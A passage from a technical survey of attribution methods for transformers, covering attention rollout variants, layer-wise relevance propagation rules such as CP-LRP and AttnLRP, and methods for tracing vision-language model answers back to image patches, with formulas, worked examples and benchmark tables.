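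T̂ᵢⱼ = (Aᵢⱼ + Iᵢⱼ) dᵢ dⱼ

Finally, it scales each row to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers together, as in rollout. Because dᵢ is the same throughout a row, the scaling cancels it, and only the weight of the source position has any effect.

The test used 800 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. Class sensitivity compares the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, and is 0 when both rank the patches in the same order. LeGrad is an earlier method that takes gradients with respect to attention weights and adds up the results over layers.

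| Method | Deletion area, ViT-Base | Class sensitivity, ViT-Base | Deletion area, ViT-Large | Class sensitivity, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.000 | 0.564 | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.000 | 0.565 | 0.000 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.309 | 0.027 | 0.609 | 0.092 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.146 | 0.343 | 0.132 |

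GMAR was almost identical to rollout, and its maps hardly changed with the class, although it uses that class's gradients. Transformer Attribution beat rollout on ViT-Base, as it did in 2021, but did worse on ViT-Large. Low class sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, because the runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, and evidence for both may lie in the same patches.

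DAP was far better than rollout on these two models, but on ViT-Tiny, the smallest model tested, its deletion area was slightly worse than rollout's (0.200 compared with 0.187). DAP also did no better than Grad-CAM on deletion in the table, and LeGrad, which doesn't multiply layers together, beat both. That fits Cui and Fan's finding that a sum over layers can replace the gradient rule.

Jo and colleagues also tested a simpler version that runs plain rollout and multiplies the finished map by the Grad-CAM weights. On ViT-Base, its class sensitivity was 0.252, compared with 0.259 for the full method, DAP. When the model saw only the top tenth of the patches, it kept 62.9% of its original confidence with the simpler version and 63.3% with DAP. Applying the weights in every layer did make the intermediate maps agree much better with the final one, but part of that agreement comes automatically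 from using the same weights in every layer.

Using one weight per patch throughout the network can also block a real route. Suppose Grad-CAM gives the dog patch a weight of 1 and the grass patch a weight of 0 in the two-layer example. DAP then gives the dog 0.13 and the grass 0. This looks like a good map of the photograph, but the zero weight has removed everything that passed through the grass patch's position, including the route that supplied most of the dog's score under both rollout and the gradient rule.

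## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the answer's logit among the inputs, whereas the gradient rule's scores do not add up to any quantity in the model. If the logit for "dog" is 5, LRP places 5 units of relevance at the output and splits them backward, one layer at a time, until they reach the inputs. Bach and colleagues proposed the method for image classifiers in 2015. Applying it to transformers required new rules for attention, and researchers still disagree about which rules are right.

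### The split in a linear layer

A linear layer computes each output unit j as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias:

zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The basic LRP rule, called the ε-rule, splits the unit's relevance in proportion to what each input added to that sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer has two output units and no biases. Its two inputs are 2, from a dog patch, and 1, from a grass patch.

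| | Unit A | Unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the dog | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | |
| Added by the grass | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | |
| Output z | 2 | 2 | |
| Relevance to split | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Dog's share | 3/2 × 4 = 6 | 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Grass's share | −1/2 × 4 = −2 | 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 | −1.5 |

The inputs' shares add up to the same 5 units of relevance that came from the layer above. This property, called conservation, lets us read each share as an amount of the logit. The grass gets a negative share because it lowered the activation of unit A, which carried most of the relevance.

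Conservation alone doesn't make a split correct, since a rule that assigned all the relevance to the first token would also satisfy it. In a linear network without biases, however, the ε-rule's shares equal the leave-one-out scores, because setting an input to zero removes from the output exactly the amount the rule assigned to that input.

A bias also receives a share of the relevance. If unit A had a bias of 2, its output would be 4, and its 4 units of relevance would go to the dog (3), the grass (−1) and the bias (2). *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts the bias's share as preserved, because a bias can be treated as an extra input that is always 1. But the scores on a heat map then no longer add up to the logit.

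The rule can also produce very large relevance scores when a unit's output is near zero. If the dog and the grass added 3 and −2.9 to unit A, its output would be 0.1, and a relevance of 4 would be split into 120 for the dog and −116 for the grass. This is rarely a problem if units with outputs near zero also receive relevance near zero.

Unlike rollout and ALTI, LRP also propagates relevance through the feed-forward networks. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so it passes all its relevance back to that input. Layer normalisation is harder to handle because doubling a vector hardly changes its normalised version, so a first-order approximation assigns almost no relevance to the vector and nearly all of it to a hidden bias. Ali and colleagues solved this in 2022 by treating the standard deviation as a constant, and later versions of LRP do the same.

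### Two ways through attention

In a linear layer the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary. Attention multiplies two quantities that the model computes from its input, the attention weights A and the value vectors V:

O = AV

Applying the ε-rule twice, first with A as the fixed weights and then with V, would give each factor the full relevance of the product and double the total. The attention weights also come from a softmax, so each weight depends on the scores of all the source positions.

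CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced, holds the attention weights fixed. Attention then becomes a linear layer with weights A, and all the relevance goes to the value vectors:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ R(Oⱼₚ) × AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (Oⱼₚ + ε)

Here i is the source position, j is the position being updated, and p is a component of the value vector. The queries and keys receive no relevance.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the relevance of each product to the value and half to the attention weight. More generally, it gives each of N multiplied factors 1/N. This equals the Shapley value if a missing factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero unless every factor is present. An attention weight receives

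R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ R(Oⱼₚ) × AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

and each value gets half of what CP-LRP would give it. AttnLRP then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax to the scores Z:

R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ × (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ))

The bracket compares the relevance of one weight with the share it would have received if the total relevance had been divided in proportion to the weights. Finally, each score is a product of a query and a key, and each of them receives half of the score's relevance.

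Suppose T's scores for the dog and grass patches are 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The patches' values are 4 and 0, so the head outputs 3, and it receives 3 units of relevance from above.

| Where the relevance goes | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Dog patch's value | 3 | 1.5 |
| Grass patch's value | 0 | 0 |
| Query at T | 0 | 0.206 |
| Key at the dog patch | 0 | 0.206 |
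| Not passed on by the softmax | 0 | 1.088 |

If the word "animal" in the question shaped T's query, AttnLRP can give "animal" some credit for directing the head to the dog, while CP-LRP can't do so through this head. The drawback of AttnLRP in this example is that more than a third of the relevance isn't propagated past the softmax. If T gave all its attention to the dog patch, the bracket would be zero and the query and key would receive no relevance, however much they contributed to directing the head there.

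### The case for going through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax should absorb some relevance. Even when all N scores are zero, it outputs weights of 1/N, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs, as in a layer with a bias.

Two other methods force the softmax to conserve relevance. One spreads the relevance that would otherwise be absorbed evenly over the scores, and the other passes each weight's relevance straight back to its own score. Both can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step then divides by a number close to zero. When these methods were tested on LLaMA 2-7B, relevance values reached about 10¹⁵ and the heat maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

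The table shows some of their results. For the first three columns, they removed pixels or tokens in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a passage of text.

| Method | ViT-Base, photographs | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word | Mixtral 8x7B, answer in a passage |
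|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Gradient rule | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP did best in every column, partly because of its attention rules and partly because of its new rules for other parts of the model. The feed-forward networks in LLaMA 2 also multiply two computed quantities, and Mixtral adds a softmax that chooses which feed-forward networks to use. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's, the scores rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on film reviews, from 7.85 to 9.49 on next words, and from 0.50 to 0.70 on Mixtral. The attention rules therefore account for roughly half of AttnLRP's gain over CP-LRP in each case.

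On photographs, the choice of rule for ordinary linear layers mattered far more than how the softmax was handled. Relevance maps for vision transformers tend to be noisy, and the γ-rule reduces the noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's output. With γ = 0.25, the dog's contribution of 3 to unit A counts as 3.75, so the dog and the grass get 1.36 and −0.36 of the unit's relevance instead of 1.5 and −0.5. Switching CP-LRP to this rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and also propagating relevance through the softmax added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in vision transformers when computing time matters. A weakness of the γ-rule is that γ has to be chosen to suit the model and the data.

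### When the order of multiplication changes the scores

An attribution method has implementation invariance if it gives the same scores for any two networks that always produce the same output for the same input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to prove that AttnLRP lacks this property.

If a network first multiplies 2 by 3 and then multiplies the result by 4, the last step gives 12 units of relevance to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate result. The intermediate result splits its 12 between the 2 and the 3, so the three inputs get (6, 6, 12). If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get (12, 6, 6). The function is the same, and setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24 in both networks. (If one treated all three as factors of a single product, the 1/N rule would give each of them 8.)

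Linear attention has no softmax, so a model can compute it as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). You et al. built a small network for each order, gave both the same trained weights, and used them to classify handwritten digits. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had an average correlation of 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing an input, were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither map was useful by that measure. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so a method can be unaffected by the order of computation and still disagree with leave-one-out.

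The experiment shows that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer arranged a calculation. It doesn't show that AttnLRP's maps of ordinary transformers are wrong, because the softmax in standard attention comes between the two products and prevents this regrouping. The dependence could matter for recent models that use linear attention in most of their layers. You and colleagues suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as one operation, but they did not develop a rule for doing so.

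### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time. The gap in the table is again the area between the two removal curves, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, gap |
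|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on single sentences (SST), but hardly better on full reviews (IMDB). AttnLRP had done better in the earlier removal tests. It still had a slightly larger gap on SST, but CP-LRP had the larger gap on IMDB.

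Leave-one-out had a smaller gap than either method on both sets of texts. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing one word may have little effect even when the words matter together, as with the dog's head and tail. CP-LRP's higher agreement with leave-one-out shows that it better predicts the effect of removing one token, which may not be what a researcher wants to know.

You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in subsets of BERT's 12 layers. The largest improvements came in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST, while AttnLRP's rules sometimes helped more in earlier layers. They attribute this to several of the later layers spreading attention almost evenly. If the scores are large but similar, a first-order approximation barely distinguishes the tokens, although removing one could still have a large effect. However,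 the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because switching to CP-LRP also removes the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values.

### How much relevance reaches the image

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, measured how much relevance each approach keeps in vision transformers. AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the total and CP-LRP retained 0.82. They conclude that AttnLRP's map sharpens the picture but does not divide up the logit. Achtibat and colleagues' argument about hidden biases explains where the missing relevance went, but the scores in the heat map still add up to less than a third of the logit.

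The map that kept less relevance was still better at locating the object in ViT-Base. Its highest point fell on the object in 78% of photographs, compared with 70% for HiLRP, which uses CP-LRP's rule for attention. On DeiT-Base, a vision transformer of similar design, HiLRP did better, with 90% against 84%. Each model was tested on 100 photographs, so these gaps are only eight and six images.

HiLRP is mainly meant to extend LRP to vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution as they process it. Swin, for example, joins the vectors of neighbouring patches and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Joining only rearranges numbers, so relevance can pass through unchanged, and the multiplication is a linear layer. To cover a new model, a researcher sorts its operations into four types (linear maps, products of computed quantities, normalisations and rearrangements), each with its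 own rule.

Without these additional rules, AttnLRP could fail unnoticed. On Swin-B, the relevance at the input was 3.08 times the logit, and on four other models it was zero because positive and negative scores cancelled. The highest point of the relevance maps still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of photographs, so a localisation test would not have revealed the error.

HiLRP's relevance totals on these five models ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues describe these totals as valid because the rules conserve relevance back to the tokens, and attribute the remaining loss to the γ-rule in the layers that turn pixels into tokens. But a map that accounts for 13% of the logit is hard to interpret as showing how the logit divides among the inputs. They also found that the γ setting affected conservation as well as the map's appearance in one of the models with linear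 attention.

### Relevance for positions

A vision transformer's input is the sum of a patch's content and a position embedding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers score only the content. If the content and the position embedding add 3 and 1 to a component that has 8 units of relevance, the ε-rule gives them 6 and 2 units. Ignoring the position embedding's 2 units breaks conservation. In three sizes of DeiT, position embeddings held 9% to 22% of all relevance.

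Many language models use rotary encoding, in which every layer rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it a share of the query's and key's relevance. This works only if relevance passes through the softmax to the queries and keys. In CP-LRP it does not, so the method cannot assign relevance to rotary positions, which is a reason to propagate relevance through the softmax.

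To show that positions can matter on their own, they construct a small model whose attention depends only on the distance between tokens and whose value vectors are all the same constant. They call existing LRP rules unfaithful here because the rules give every token a score of zero. One could defend the zeros, since changing a token's content would not change the output. The disagreement is about whether a token's position counts as part of the input.

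PA-LRP adds the positions' relevance to AttnLRP's scores. On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, this raised one removal score from 0.779 to 0.796. The same measure rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, and barely changed on next-word prediction, from 0.559 to 0.562. Using positions alone gave 0.771 on the reviews, almost as high as AttnLRP, and 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions, slightly higher than AttnLRP.

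On ImageNet with DeiT, PA-LRP did better than AttnLRP in all six tests that removed the least relevant pixels first. For the predicted class in DeiT-Base, the area under the accuracy curve rose from 52.2 to 55.0. PA-LRP did worse in three of the six tests that removed the most relevant pixels first. Its maps tend to cover the whole object, while AttnLRP's pick out a few patches. This may explain the mixed result, because when a map covers the whole object, the object's pixels are removed late in the first set of tests, but the most important patches don't necessarily rank highest.

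The gain also depends on how the scores are combined. Bakish and colleagues keep each layer's positional relevance separate and add up only the positive values. Without this step, the score on film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Because the final map leaves out negative values, it doesn't add up to the logit either, even though missing relevance was the original objection to the older methods.

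### A comparison with ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit is the version of ALTI that explains a chosen word. It splits the word's logit among the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks, then uses ALTI's closeness scores to trace the attention blocks' shares back to the tokens. Unlike LRP, it doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' shares any further.

Arras and colleagues compared the two on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often at least one of a method's two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. The LRP results use fixed attention weights, as in CP-LRP.

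| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 but AttnLRP leads on Llama 3. Llama's feed-forward networks, unlike GPT-2's, multiply two computed quantities. Achtibat and colleagues' results suggest that this would favour AttnLRP on Llama. But AttnLRP also beat LRP on BERT, whose feed-forward networks don't include this multiplication. In the sentences Arras and colleagues inspected, ALTI-Logit also gave high scores to Llama's start-of-text token, a common attention sink.

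The two studies rank AttnLRP and CP-LRP in opposite order on BERT. AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb, while CP-LRP was better at predicting the effect of removing a word from a film review. The studies also judged the methods by different standards. The verb test assumes that a model chose the right verb because of its subject. This is plausible for grammar, but a model could also use other words, and the test would then penalise a method for reporting them.

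The signs of the scores were less informative than their order. Arras and colleagues checked whether tokens in the subject had positive scores and all other tokens had zero or negative ones. ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP did worse than random scores on this measure. But a positive score on another word isn't necessarily an error, since that word can also support the right verb form.

### Relevance scores for attention heads

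LRP assigns relevance to every unit it passes on its way back to the inputs, so adding up the relevance of a head's output gives a score for that head. A single backward pass scores every head. If the gradients invented for the dog and the grass also hold under LRP's rules, head a gets 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 and head b gets 0.06 + 0.60 = 0.66. Head a puts the larger share of its attention on the image, but on balance it lowers the score for "dog".

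In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues used LRP to rank heads in translation models. They traced relevance back from the model's prediction only as far as the encoder layer whose heads they wanted to compare, since they did not need scores for the input words. They concluded that a few specialised heads contribute most to the predictions and that the rest can be pruned. Pruning is a stronger test than the ranking, because it shows how the model performs without those heads.

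Scores for heads can also help determine scores for tokens. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) separates the relevance passing through important heads from that passing through other heads. It uses the important heads to build the final map, so the map depends on identifying the right heads first.

Arras and colleagues implement the rules by changing a few operations so that the network's output stays the same but its gradients change. Multiplying each activation by its modified gradient then gives the relevance. For the equal split, they replace a product with half of itself plus a copy of the other half that is treated as a constant, which halves the gradient. On two test models, this method ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that works directly on the record of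 operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so it doesn't need separate code for each model. The total relevance is worth checking with any such implementation. Nishankar and colleagues warn that if one normalisation layer keeps its ordinary gradient, each token's relevance in deep layers can sum to exactly zero without any error message.

*RelP* (2025) applies these modified gradients to finding the components behind a behaviour. The direct way to do this is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation a with its activation a′ from a contrasting input, such as a sentence with the names swapped, and measures how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the answer's score y:

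Estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP. The two can differ greatly at a curved activation function such as GELU, which GPT-2 uses in its feed-forward networks. GELU turns an input of −0.75 into −0.17, and its slope there is almost zero. If patching changes the input to 0, the output rises by 0.17, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. LRP's coefficient is the output divided by the input, −0.17/−0.75 = 0.23, which correctly predicts the rise of 0.17. This prediction is exact only because the new input is 0. If patching changed the input to 1, the output would rise by 1.01 and RelP would predict 0.40, which is too low but much closer than attribution patching's estimate.

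*RelP* compared both estimates with the results of activation patching on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, using 100 sentences of the kind in which "John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". RelP was more accurate, particularly for the outputs of feed-forward networks and for the running sum that the residual connections carry. Its advantage for attention heads was less clear, so the results are weaker evidence for using RelP to rank heads. The test compared the estimates only with activation patching on one task, so it doesn't show how well RelP would predict the effect of removing a component altogether.

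## Tracing a vision-language model's answer back to the image

A classifier gives one score to explain, but a vision-language model may generate hundreds of tokens, each with its own logit and attribution map. Each generated token also becomes an input for later tokens. Gradient and relevance methods can explain any of these logits, so a researcher has to choose which ones to explain and how to combine the maps.

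### Which words to explain and which patches to credit

Suppose a model writes "The dog is on the left". A map for "dog" should show the evidence for the animal, while a map for "left" may depend on the rest of the photograph. The maps for "the" and "is" probably reflect grammar more than the image. The model predicts "dog" from the vector at "The", so a map for "dog" has to use the attention weights at "The". The weights at "dog" show where the model attends after it has written the word.

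To explain the whole answer at once, one can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(answer) = Σₜ log p(token t | image, question, earlier tokens)

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the tokens' gradients, so a single backward pass is enough for the whole answer. This shortcut doesn't work for methods that discard negative values, because a link's positive effect on one token no longer cancels its negative effect on another.

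The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives the image tokens. Most methods stop at these tokens and draw each token's score at the location of its patch. This is possible with LLaVA, despite the mixing, because its connector converts each patch's vector separately. Other connectors use a fixed set of learned queries that each collect content from the whole image. BLIP-2, for example, passes 32 of the resulting vectors to its language model, and none of them corresponds to a single patch. The attribution then has to continue backward through the connector to reach the patches. If a token has a relevance of 2 and 60% of its content came from the dog patch and 40% from the grass patch, the patches would get 1.2 and 0.8.

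### Attention and relevance side by side

LVLM-Interpret, the tool from Stan and colleagues, offers raw attention and relevance maps for the words of an answer. The relevance maps adapt the gradient rule of Chefer and colleagues, and the tool can continue propagating relevance through the vision encoder.

The team used it to study LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs that are hard for such models. In one photograph of a garbage truck, the model agreed that the door was open or closed, depending on which the question suggested. The relevance scores for "open" and "closed" were higher on the text than on the image. For a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt, the relevance was higher on the image. When the team recoloured the shirt purple or green, the answer changed to match, and rewording the question did not change it.

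The contradictory answers are good evidence that the model was following the question, regardless of the relevance scores. The scores are harder to interpret, because some attribution methods tend to rank text above image patches even when the image matters. Two examples are also too few to show that low image relevance generally predicts this kind of mistake.

The tool's third display is meant to find the smallest set of image tokens whose removal would change a word. It takes the 50 image tokens with the highest attention weights, infers a graph of causal links from the last layer's attention, and selects the tokens closest to the word in that graph. Since this calculation uses only attention weights, an ablation is still needed to confirm that removing the selected tokens would change the word.

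*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) tested whether attention or relevance gives the better map, which Stan and colleagues did not measure. It compared them on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and found a large difference. The photographs and questions came from VQA-HAT, a dataset with heat maps of where people looked for the answer. The first column of the table gives each map's average value over the 5% of locations that people marked most strongly, after rescaling the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second column gives the rank correlation with the human map. The last two give deletion and insertion areas for the top 30% of patches, on a scale where a blurred image scores 0 and the original image scores 1.

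| Method | Score where people looked | Rank correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged over layers | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Gradient rule, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Gradient rule, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
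| Human heat map | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The gradient rule had beaten raw attention on LXMERT and VisualBERT in 2021. Here, when it used all the layers, it did worse than raw attention on every measure and scored the regions people looked at below average. Restricting it to the last 12 layers reversed the result. Shen attributes the poor result with all layers to noise from the early layers, which builds up in a deep model.

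### GLIMPSE

GLIMPSE changes the gradient rule in three places. Within a layer, it gives more weight to heads whose attention coincides with large positive gradients, instead of averaging all heads equally. Across layers, it weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Finally, it combines the maps of all the generated tokens into one map of the image, weighting each token by

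βₜ ∝ pₜ × aₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gave the token and aₜ is the token's average relevance to the words of the question. If "mustard" has a probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, and "jar" has 0.9 and 0.1, the map for "mustard" counts four times as much.

Removing GLIMPSE's depth factor lowered the score where people looked from 1.014 to −0.210, a much larger drop than from averaging the heads equally (to 0.950) or leaving out the tokens' probabilities (to 0.798). The factor is proportional to e^(0.2ℓ) for layer ℓ, so in a 64-layer model the last 12 layers hold about 91% of the total before the gradients are applied. GLIMPSE formally uses every layer, but much of its advantage over the plain rule seems to come from nearly ignoring the early ones.

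Weighting by probability also limits what the final map can explain. In one answer about dishes of food, the model mentioned noodles that were not there. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region with nothing like noodles in it, but because the word had a low probability, its map had little effect on the combined one. This makes the combined map tidier, but a researcher who wants to know why the model mentioned noodles has to look at the map for that word alone.

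The human heat maps in the last row of the table did better than GLIMPSE on both deletion and insertion, although people drew them without any access to the model. A map can therefore do quite well on these tests just by marking what the question is about. The human maps are less helpful when the model uses other evidence. For example, when asked what kind of tennis court a photograph showed, the model correctly answered clay. GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while people had looked at the player.

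### Relevance maps of counting

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* applies another variant of the gradient rule to images with up to 50 simple shapes. This variant scales every row to sum to 1 in each layer and covers only the last few layers. Its formula uses the gradient of a loss that rises as the chosen word becomes less likely. As written, the formula keeps the positive gradients, which mark the links that make the word less likely, so the maps are hard to interpret unless the software reverses the sign.

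The maps did change with the wording of the question. On patterned backgrounds, naming the objects' colour or shape increased the overlap between the map and the objects in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL. Naming the colour also raised Qwen's share of exactly correct counts from 9.0% to 16.8%. But when the objects themselves had patterns, more detailed questions increased the overlap but lowered Kimi-VL's share of exactly correct counts, from 27.2% with the plainest question to 23.0% with the most detailed one.

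The number of objects had little effect on how the maps changed with the wording, but Qwen's average counting error on patterned backgrounds rose from 14% of the true count for fewer than 10 objects to 53% for 40 to 50. A map that covers every object evidently doesn't show whether the model distinguished the objects from one another.

Forcing attention onto the objects gave a similar result. In Qwen3-VL-8B, doubling the middle layers' attention to patches that contain objects cut the share of exact counts from 33% to 11%. Doubling it in the late layers, while halving the attention to the background, raised the share slightly, to 35%.

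### Raising the image's relevance during generation

Relevance scores can also change an answer as the model writes it. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, present a method called LIME (unrelated to an older attribution method of the same name). It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the keys and values in every layer before each new token. The adjustments minimise

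L = −(1/|P|) Σᵢ log [exp(Φᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Φₖ/τ)]

where Φ is a token's AttnLRP score for the next word, P is the set of image tokens, i runs over P, k runs over all input tokens, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as relevance moves from text tokens to image tokens. A second term penalises changes to the model's probabilities for the next word. LIME takes seven optimisation steps per word and then discards the adjustments.

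On the POPE questions about objects in photographs, LIME raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best of the five other methods. In a separate test, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of present objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, while the share of present objects mentioned rose slightly.

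Allouche and Keshet then reversed the objective to test whether the direction of the change mattered. They used questions about objects that were present so they could also target each object's own region.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Toward random tokens | 83.4% |
| Toward all image tokens (LIME) | 90.4% |
| Away from all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Toward the object's region | 92.1% |
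| Away from the object's region | 79.8% |

The comparison with random tokens shows that not just any adjustment of this kind helps. But the correct answer to all these questions is "yes", so a method that only made the model say "yes" more often would also do well. The gains on the full POPE benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects, suggest that LIME does more than that.

The loss treats all image tokens alike and would be lowest if they shared the relevance equally. But the share of image relevance inside the object's box rose from 0.27 to 0.35, close to the 0.37 reached when the researchers gave the method the object's location. They suggest that the penalty on changed probabilities makes the adjustments follow routes the model already uses. In 23 cases where LIME corrected a wrong answer, the image's share of all relevance rose by an average of 0.121, compared with 0.031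 in 11 cases where the answer stayed wrong.

These experiments support using AttnLRP to find internal changes that will make an answer depend more on the image. They are weaker evidence that any single map is accurate, particularly one drawn after optimisation, because LIME has by then adjusted the model to produce high scores. LIME also slows LLaVA from 3.02 tokens per second to 0.32. On POPE's easiest split, LIME had an accuracy of 90.3%, while a rival method called MemVR reached 88.5% with almost no slowdown.

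### When evidence passes through earlier words

A model that reasons before answering might write that a man is wearing a cap with a badge and then conclude that he is a police officer. When it generates "officer", it can attend to the word "badge" in its reasoning instead of the cap in the photograph. A map of direct contributions to "officer" would then show the reasoning and hardly any of the image.

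The image can influence the answer in two ways on this indirect route. The vector at "badge" may hold information from the image, which later positions can collect through attention. The image also influenced the model's choice of the word "badge", which became an input like any other once it was written. If a researcher removes the cap but keeps the written reasoning, only the first kind of influence can change. Testing the second requires letting the model write its reasoning again, as Dong and colleagues did when they blocked tokens that FlowTracer had ranked.

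Yuan and colleagues measured how much direct attribution misses in vision-language models. The image received 0.7% of the credit for an answer when they counted only direct links, 1.6% when they included paths of up to two links, 6.2% with paths of up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. In the police officer example, direct attribution ranked the patch with the officer's cap 164th of 176. The patch rose to 51st when they followed the strongest single path, through words such as "wearing" and "badge", and to 2nd when they added up all the paths.

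FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues introduced in February 2026 for text models, follows some of these paths. It first scores how much each earlier token contributes directly to the answer. It then treats the high-scoring reasoning words as targets, weighted by importance, and scores the contributions to them. After a few such steps, it combines the results. Evidence can still get too little credit if it reaches the answer through many weak paths or through more steps than FlashTrace takes.

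### VTRACE, step by step

Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, starts with a score for every pair of tokens, then adds up the paths between them, and at the end adjusts the balance between image and text. The first step uses the output-projected value vectors f, which are the vectors that attention passes on. VTRACE subtracts from each input token's vector the average over all tokens of the same kind:

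f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − mean of f over the image tokens (or over the prompt's text tokens)

The direct link from token i to a later token j is then

Wᵢⱼ = mean over layers of max(0, Σₕ αₕ f̃ᵢ · u) / ‖u‖

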